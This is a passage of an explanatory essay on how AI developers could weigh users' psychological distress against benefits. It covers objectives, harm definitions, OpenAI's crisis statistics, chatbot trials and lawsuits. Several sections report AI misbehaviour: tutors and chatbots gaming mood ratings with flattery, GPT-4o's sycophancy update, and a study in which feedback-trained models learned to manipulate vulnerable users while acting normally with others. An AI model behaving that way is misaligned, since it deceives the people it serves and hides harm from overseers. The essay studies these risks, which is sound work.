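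| A price misrepresents the harm | Set limits, deliberate about what each person is owed, and pay money as redress |
| All harms add up | Price every harm, including mild upsets |
| Only serious claims add up | Set aside weak claims and weigh the rest |

Philosophers disagree about how a person may choose between two options that are truly incomparable. Some think the person may choose either, because neither is worse than the other. Chang thinks no choice between them can be objectively rational, which is one reason she prefers to call hard cases cases of parity.

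Allowing either choice also carries a risk. Nadia could turn down £20,100 in favour of the hearing, then give up the hearing for £20,000, and end up £100 worse off through two choices that each seemed reasonable. Broome thinks this is irrational only if she endorses both choices at the same time. Chang thinks Nadia can give herself a new reason to stick with the hearing by committing to it. An organization could avoid the problem by applying one policy to all such cases.

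Setting limits avoids some of these difficulties, but it still requires comparing harms with benefits. A crisis line that accepted no risk of severe trauma to a caller would have to close, because even well-trained volunteers sometimes say the wrong thing. Its managers have to consider how many other callers the line helps when they decide how much risk to accept.

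## How could distress enter an AI objective?

A developer can include distress in an AI objective by subtracting it from the benefits at some exchange rate, by setting a limit on it, or by making its reduction the first priority. For example, the developer of a tutoring assistant that comments on students' essays might try three styles of feedback. For each style, the developer could measure how much students gained on a later test and how much distress the feedback caused them, using a distress scale from 0 to 10 with equal steps.

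| Style | Average gain in test points | Average distress |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 4 |
| Tactful | 9 | 2 |
| Soothing | 5 | 1 |

### Weights, limits and priorities

A weighted sum gives each style a score:

score = benefit − λ × distress

Here λ (lambda) is the exchange rate, the number of test points that count as much as one point of distress. The scores are 10 − 4λ for blunt feedback, 9 − 2λ for tactful feedback and 5 − λ for soothing feedback. Blunt feedback scores highest when λ is below 0.5, tactful feedback when λ is between 0.5 and 4, and soothing feedback when λ is above 4.

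The developer therefore doesn't need an exact exchange rate. If teachers set λ at 1 and parents set it at 3, both groups would choose tactful feedback. A sarcastic style that gained 8 points and caused 3 points of distress would be worse than the tactful one at any λ, because it gains less and causes more distress. However, tactful feedback is the best choice only within an eightfold range of λ. The values that courts, NICE and the Treasury put on a year of anxiety differed by up to a factor of 13, and uncertainty that wide could still change the choice.

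Instead of choosing λ, the developer can set a limit *L*:

maximize average benefit, subject to average distress ≤ *L*

With a limit of 3, the tutor does best by giving a random half of the students blunt feedback and the rest tactful feedback, for an average gain of 9.5 test points. If the limit is tightened to 2, the tutor has to give everyone tactful feedback, and the average gain falls to 9. The limit's shadow price, which is the benefit lost by tightening it one unit, is therefore 0.5 test points.

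| Limit on average distress | Best policy | Average gain | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All blunt | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Half blunt, half tactful | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Half tactful, half soothing | 7 | 4 |

The shadow prices of 0.5 and 4 are the same rates at which the best style changed under the weighted sum. A developer who sets a limit to avoid assigning a weight to distress therefore still gives it a shadow price, unless the limit is too loose to affect the choice of style. But this shadow price depends on the available styles as well as on the developer's values. If someone invented a kinder style that taught just as well, the shadow price would change even if nobody's concern about distress did.

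In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that, in general, setting limits on averages gives the same set of best trade-offs as using weighted sums. Their proof requires that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit by some margin. It also relies on mixing policies, as the tutor does when it uses two styles. They consider a limit easier to choose than a weight in practice, because it is hard to predict how much distress a particular weight will produce.

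*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes how to train language models under such a limit. One model learns to score helpfulness and another harmfulness, both from people's comparisons of responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as *r* − λ(*c* − *d*), where *r* is helpfulness, *c* is harm and *d* is the limit. Training raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below.

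The same method could train the tutor with a limit of 3. At first λ is zero, so the tutor gives blunt feedback and causes 4 points of distress. Because this is over the limit, λ rises. Once λ passes 0.5, the tutor switches to tactful feedback, distress drops to 2 and λ starts to fall. It then hovers around 0.5, so training finds the shadow price by itself. Knowing this price isn't enough to choose a policy, because blunt feedback, tactful feedback and every mixture of them have the same score at 0.5. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the best policy under a limit always maximizes the weighted sum at the right λ, but other policies may maximize it too.

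A limit on the average allows severe distress as long as it is rare. If 80% of students felt no distress (0) and 20% felt the worst possible (10), the average would be 2. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a newer method that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead. The developer can also only estimate the average from a sample, so the model may exceed the limit unnoticed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the model will meet the limit with high probability.

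Developers can also combine the two forms. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives weights to some goals and limits to others, with a separate λ for each limit. A tutor could then trade learning against enjoyment at a fixed rate while keeping humiliation under a limit.

Under strict priority, the system pursues its first goal as far as possible and uses the second only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms for this. If reducing distress comes first, the tutor will always be soothing, and if it can decline to comment, it will do so and teach nothing. If learning comes first, the tutor will be blunt and will consider distress only when choosing between equally effective comments.

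A very large λ can lead to the same choice as strict priority, but how large it must be depends on the options. Among the three styles, soothing feedback wins for any λ above 4. But suppose a fourth style caused 0.99 points of distress and taught nothing. Under strict priority, the AI would choose it over the soothing style because it causes 0.01 points less distress. Under a weighted sum, the AI would choose it only if λ were above 500.

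The obvious remedy is a threshold. If the developer treats all distress up to 2 as acceptable, the tutor can choose the tactful style, much as it would under a limit. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier methods for training systems with ranked goals had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes that help in many cases.

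### Leaving distress out

If the objective doesn't mention distress, λ is zero and the tutor gives blunt feedback. The damage is limited because the tutor has only three styles to choose from. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that can keep finding ways to improve its score. A person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can sacrifice a little more of it to improve one that the objective includes.

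One illustration of the model is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective.

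Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. A developer who checked the system at that point would think it was working well. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

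Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, that under two conditions the total will eventually fall below any level, however low. One condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, either becomes impossible or makes the world bad. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough to outweigh everything the system gains. A student's irritation at a rude comment probably can't get that bad, but lasting trauma might.

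The theorems also assume that the attributes compete. If calm students learn better, a tutor trained only to improve test scores will at first reduce distress too, even though its objective doesn't include distress. The conflict begins once no available teaching style improves both test scores and distress.

One remedy is to have the system leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but the developer has to know what to protect, and the omitted attributes are often the ones nobody thought of or could measure. The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it includes whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this leads to steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The tutor's developer would need to keep checking students'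 distress even while the objective left it out.

### Optimizing a mood rating

If the developer includes distress, the system will optimize a measurement of it. *RLVER* (2025) describes training a chatbot to be empathetic by basing its reward on a simulated user's mood. The simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. The paper presents these scores as easier to interpret than a learned reward model, and as a way to reduce the risk that the chatbot finds loopholes. But the scores track only the simulated user's mood, and a real person might react differently.

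A rating that accurately tracks distress for most replies can become misleading when an AI system optimizes it. Suppose most of an AI tutor's possible replies reduce a student's distress by up to 2 points and raise the student's mood rating by the same amount, but one in 1,000 is flattery that raises the rating by 3 points and leaves the distress unchanged. If the tutor generates 10 possible replies and sends the one with the highest expected rating, it will send flattery about 1% of the time. If it generates 1,000, it will do so about 63% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. Generating more replies therefore raises the average rating but eventually makes the tutor less helpful.

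This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyzes when this happens by treating the measurement as the true goal plus an error. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, optimizing the measurement keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. This is more realistic for mood ratings, since a tutor can influence both how students feel and how they answer.

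An AI trained to raise students' average rating could ask for ratings just after a compliment, or avoid telling students they are failing. The most upset students might also stop answering, which would raise the average without helping anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which training on user feedback led to manipulative behavior. Some of it resembled a reported case of a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to do something highly harmful.

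*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimized for well-being, recommends asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, partly with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after validating them. Asking later makes flattery less rewarding because its effect may have worn off. But the answers may miss a short episode of fear, and they also reflect everything else that has happened since the conversation.

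### Distress compared with what?

A student who has just failed an exam will be distressed whatever an AI tutor writes. That distress doesn't affect how the tutor ranks its possible replies to the student, because it changes every reply's score by the same amount. But if the objective penalizes all distress among the tutor's users, the tutor can improve its score by driving unhappy students away. To avoid this, the objective has to separate distress the tutor causes from distress with other causes.

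Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm as a shortfall from a default level of well-being, provided that the action caused it. They compare the actual outcome with the default or with the outcome of an alternative action, whichever is worse:

harm = max(0, min(default, alternative) − actual)

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure any of them gives. In one of the paper's examples, a diner owes a waiter a customary tip of $20 but has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $5, she hasn't harmed the waiter, because she couldn't have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4, not $19.

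Under this definition, how much harm the tutor does depends on the default. If the default is the 2 points of distress that a typical teacher's comments cause, blunt feedback does 2 points of harm and the other styles do none. If the default is no distress, blunt feedback does 3 points of harm and tactful feedback does 1. Soothing feedback does none, even though it causes 1 point of distress, because the tutor had no less distressing style available.

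Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default level. The harm is how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken the default action, or zero if they would have been no better off. If the default is to give no feedback, and students would then feel no distress, the three styles do 4, 2 and 1 points of harm. If the default is tactful feedback, only blunt feedback does harm.

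Richens and colleagues put this into an objective by subtracting harm from utility, the overall value of the outcome to the user:

adjusted utility = utility − λ × harm

Utility already includes the harm once, so λ is the extra weight on harm. When λ is 1, the system accepts one more unit of harm only if it expects at least two more units of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose slightly lower than the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. Harm here means how much worse off the drug left patients than they would have been without it.

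Their example of a financial assistant shows why the cause of a loss matters. Alice has invested $80, and the assistant can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalizes risk never makes this trade. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalizes only the harm it causes never lowers her expected return. By the same reasoning, a tutor that penalized all distress might discourage a nervous student from taking an exam they wanted to take.

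### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The two definitions can disagree substantially. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer Treatment 1.

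Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so it harms no one. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of them would have died anyway, so it harms 10% of patients.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and consider every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients because it directly causes all the deaths that follow it. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. The remaining 4% would have died with either treatment or none. This calculation assumes that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent.

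| | Recover | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would look better than Treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility. If survival is worth 1, no treatment has a utility of 0.5 and Treatment 2 has an adjusted utility of 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 2 is better as long as λ is below 3. Richens and colleagues also object that comparing a drug with the best possible choice for each patient makes the drug look harmful even if it never left anyone worse off. Medical trials usually compare a drug with a placebo.

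Recovery rates alone can't show how much harm a treatment does in Richens and colleagues' sense, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. If half of untreated patients recover and 80% of treated ones do, the treatment could be harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows a similar limit on what an AI system's behavior can reveal about the harm it expects to cause. For the tutor, even a randomized trial would show only the average effect of blunt feedback. Some students might be much worse off than with tactful feedback and others better off, and the developer would need further evidence or assumptions to find out how many.

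The choice of default often depends on what someone owes the person affected. Richens and colleagues say that a bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient has failed to help, whereas a doctor who neglects a duty to treat has done harm. A chatbot advising the patient with the worrying test result could resemble either. If it avoids mentioning cancer and the patient delays a scan, it has done no harm compared with giving no advice, but it may have done serious harm compared with what a careful doctor would have done.

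People can reasonably disagree about which default outcome to use when judging harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than human experts overall but misses a tumor that a human would probably have found. The patient's family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the better system. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage of their definition that both sides must state their defaults openly.

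### Adding up risks of harm

Once a developer has defined harm to one person, the simplest way to combine it across people is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leaves out how the risk is spread across people. Suppose one person out of 100 has to suffer a harm. A policy could choose Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is the same in each case, but choosing Bob seems unfair to him, and the lottery makes everyone worry. If the harm is distress, the total should include that worry.

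Heidari and colleagues explain such reactions with probability weights. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If they treat a 1% chance like 5% and a 50% chance like 45%, the lottery counts as 100 × 0.05 = 5 units of harm, the coin toss as 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, and the certain harm to Bob as 1. The coin toss then has the least weighted harm, which fits the finding that people often favor spreading a risk over a few people but not over everyone.

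Heidari and colleagues don't recommend setting policy this way. Beckers and colleagues add that people often ignore small risks they know from experience, such as driving. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A system that copied these weights could make the same mistake for millions of users.

Developers can also consider the worst case. Suppose 10% of the tutor's students are very anxious. They feel 8.5 points of distress after blunt feedback, 6.5 after tactful and 1 after soothing. The other students feel 3.5, 1.5 and 1, so the averages are the same as before. With λ at 1 and the same test gains for everyone, the scores are:

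| Style | Most students | Anxious students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Tactful | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Soothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Tactful feedback has the highest average score. The maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, favors soothing feedback, because no student scores below 4 with it. The minimax regret rule is based on how far each option could fall short of the best one for a given student, and it selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. That maximum is 2.5 for blunt feedback, 1.5 for tactful and 3.5 for soothing, so the rule selects tactful feedback. Neither rule requires an estimate of how many students are anxious. This helps when the developer has no idea, but maximin would select soothing feedback for everyone even if only one student in a million were anxious.

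Beckers and colleagues suggest taking into account who bears the harm. The developer lists in advance the groups that a policy shouldn't burden disproportionately, and adds a fixed penalty if the average harm to any of them exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. With tactful feedback, the anxious students' distress is 4.5 points above the average. If the developer allows a gap of 3, a penalty of more than 3 points would make soothing feedback the best choice. The developer has to choose both the allowed gap and the penalty, and the system can't protect groups missing from the list.

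If the tutor could recognize anxious students, it could use the soothing style for them and the tactful style for everyone else. The average score would be 7.15, slightly higher than with any single style. But the anxious students would gain 5 test points instead of 9, and some of them might prefer the larger gain despite the distress.

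## How do AI developers measure and weigh psychological harm now?

Published figures on large chatbots come mostly from analyzing conversations, whereas a tutoring company could ask students to rate their distress from 0 to 10. OpenAI, for example, counts conversations that show signs of a crisis and checks whether ChatGPT's replies follow the company's rules. These methods don't measure how distressed users were or how much of the distress the chatbot caused. Researchers have tried to measure both in randomized trials.

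### Counting people in distress

In early 2025, some ChatGPT users were having long, delusional conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By October, the company had published estimates of these signs in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The lower rows of the table show how much an update to its GPT-5 model improved the replies.

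| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in rule-breaking replies in real use (estimate) | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Test replies that followed the rules, before and after the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

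The weekly figure for suicide covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes hints of suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance covers signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

These small percentages represent a lot of people. Platformer calculated that, among 800 million weekly users, 560,000 were showing signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.2 million were having conversations that indicated suicidal plans. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate hadn't changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have been having conversations that indicated suicidal plans.

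The estimates depend heavily on the detector because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are discussing suicidal plans, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake. A company that counted flags would report a rate of 0.63%, about four times the true rate. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms. Any setting it chooses implies a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one crisis.

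The rates also don't measure harm from ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been suicidal without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation.

### Grading the replies

OpenAI writes detailed guides describing good and bad replies for each kind of sensitive conversation. Clinicians compare replies from different models, and language models acting as automated graders score much larger sets. The main automated score is the share of replies that don't break the rules, so a slightly cold reply and a dangerous one can count equally if both break a rule.

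Pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement could be chance, and how much depends on how often they called replies undesirable. Two clinicians who each called a random half of the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time. If each called a random fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time, so an actual rate of 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

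Scores also depend on which conversations are tested. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. Two months later, on a new and deliberately difficult test, the August version of GPT-5 followed the rules in only 27% of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions. Both results can be true because OpenAI chose cases for the new test that its models handled badly. For the same reason, the updated model's score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

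OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model could improve at everything in the guides while still upsetting people in ways the guides leave out.

More recent tests cover risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the updates raised the rate of safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within a single long conversation. A 50% rise could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so it doesn't show how often the model still fails. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, which suggests that the extra caution did little to make those replies worse.

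OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further gains on conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm, as well as fewer refusals of harmless requests. When a model improves on both measures, the developer doesn't have to decide how many needless refusals are worth one prevented harm.

### What randomized trials have found

A randomized trial can show whether a chatbot changes how people feel. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

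The differences between these groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, participants who discussed personal topics finished 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics, and participants with a voice chatbot finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than those who typed. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so all of these effects are around a twentieth of a standard deviation. The calculations adjusted for the time each person spent chatting, which could distort the comparison because the voice chatbots led people to chat for longer.

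Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have used ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but because there was no group without a chatbot, the season could explain that as easily as ChatGPT could. The average participant chatted for just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user for about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

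The findings on heavy users led safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months.

A larger British trial varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being before and after.

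Warmer versions of the chatbot made people feel slightly better right after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional health after a month. The estimated difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Warmer versions did increase attachment. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

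Participants who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have done harm, because the personal group was no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, while the politics group was better off. But Kirk and colleagues recruited the single-use group for a separate study, so the comparison with that group wasn't randomized.

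An effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter for a product this widely used. If, as a rough conversion, one standard deviation of emotional health were equivalent to 2 points of life satisfaction, a harm of 0.05 standard deviations would be 0.1 points. At the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY, a month of that harm would be valued at about £108 per person, or £108 million for a million users.

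Trials of this size can also miss rare, severe harms. If none of the 2,028 participants had suffered a mental health crisis because of the chatbot, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 1 in 680. Among 900 million users, that would be about 1.3 million people. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare, and a general sample contains few people at the highest risk.

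Trials of commercial companion chatbots have been smaller. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health. A trial with about 90 people in each group will usually detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, eight times the largest emotional harm consistent with the British result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

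The evidence on longer use is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. But users chose how much to use the chatbot, so losing friends could also have led them to use it more. The researchers used a statistical correction for the 63% of users who didn't return, but it works only if their model of who dropped out is right.

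### Training on user approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

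Before the release, a few expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favorable numbers. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

This is the same problem the AI tutor had with mood ratings, but in a real product. The damage can also fall on a small group. In the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception*, a model trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behavior would probably have missed the manipulation.

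The British trial suggests that users' approval can mislead developers even when the users aren't vulnerable and their ratings are sincere. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and participants never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would reward warmth almost three times as much as one who used ratings from a month later.

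Developers can change which ratings they use, but they still have to decide what to do when a user's approval and long-term interests conflict. They mostly make that decision in their published principles.

### Judgment instead of prices

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks the model to weigh the harms and benefits of its actions. Factors include how probable a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. Anthropic sets no weights or prices for these factors. The document has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build biological weapons, but causing distress isn't on it, so Anthropic leaves distress to the model's judgment.

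For example, when a patient pastes a worrying test result into Claude on a Friday evening, a weekend of fear is likely, but it's moderate and will pass. A delayed scan is less likely to do harm, but the harm could be severe and permanent. Anthropic's considerations cover these differences, but they don't specify how many weekends of fear would have to be prevented to justify one delayed scan. Anthropic does say that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so Claude can word its answer compassionately but can't mislead the patient to spare them fear.

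The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. This treats the reply as a policy for many people, but Claude has to choose it without the values a health service would assign to each outcome.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked rules. In October 2025 OpenAI made several of its aims for distressed users more explicit. Its models should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming delusions, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. For users who appear to be under 18, the company sets stricter limits on emotional reliance and several other topics, and trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay. These limits in effect give psychological harm more weight relative to other goals for younger users, though OpenAI doesn't express the difference as a number.

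Principles that don't assign numbers to harms let a model respond to details that no value set includes, such as whether the patient has someone with them. They also avoid the risk that a single wrong number distorts every conversation. But outsiders can't easily check whether the model treats similar cases alike. They have to infer a chatbot's priorities from its behavior, whereas a health service publishes values that critics can challenge.

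### Inferring a model's own exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a way to make such inferences. They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

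where Φ converts the standardized gap into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, which suggests that their preferences were more coherent.

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity *N* of each good and fitted the curve

utility = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to value lives very differently by nationality, treating roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, which OpenAI presumably never intended.

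A developer could apply the method to distress. Suppose a model's utility for preventing *N* days of severe fear is ln(*N*) + 2, and its utility for preventing *N* days of delay is ln(*N*). Preventing one day of fear then counts as much as preventing e², or about 7.4, days of delay. Because the utilities are logarithmic, small changes in them can greatly change this exchange rate. If rewording the questions raised or lowered the first utility by 0.7, the rate would double to about 15 or halve to about 3.7. If *a*, the coefficient of ln(*N*), were 0.5 for both utilities instead of 1, the same shift would change the rate by a factor of about four.

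Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' stated preferences changed with the format of the question. GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by country largely disappeared when it could also answer that it had no preference. Forcing a choice may make a slight leaning look like a firm valuation, and the same could happen with a person choosing between two options that are on a par.

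Even a stable rate would come from survey answers, which might not match how the model replies to patients. A model whose survey answers accept three days of delay to prevent a day of fear might still name cancer in the first sentence of its reply. To measure the rate that affects patients, a developer would have to vary the fear and the delay at stake in realistic conversations and record what the model writes.

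### Lawsuits over psychological harm

Courts may eventually set their own monetary value on psychological harm from chatbots. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying the initial filings leave out many of the facts. More cases followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one brought by a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide.

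OpenAI faced 13 new complaints in a single week in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, who followed a similar suit by Florida in June. They accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. Of the five private suits, one is a proposed class action over children's data. The others include a case over the death of a 15-year-old and claims for mental health harms, which were announced that week by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

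No verdict or settlement so far seems to have publicly set a dollar amount for psychological harm from a chatbot. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, but they didn't disclose the terms. Lawsuits brought by states may not produce a usable amount either, because penalties under consumer protection law usually depend on the number of violations, not on how much anyone suffered.

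Private lawsuits could put a dollar figure on psychological harm, but the plaintiffs first have to show that the chatbot caused it. Many people who confide in a chatbot are already unwell, so a jury may have to separate the effect of its replies from that of an existing illness. The EU's new product liability rules could lead to similar cases in Europe. The cases most likely to reach a verdict involve death or serious illness. An award of several million dollars for a suicide would give developers a strong reason to prevent another, but it wouldn't help them decide how much weight to give milder distress, such as a weekend of fear.
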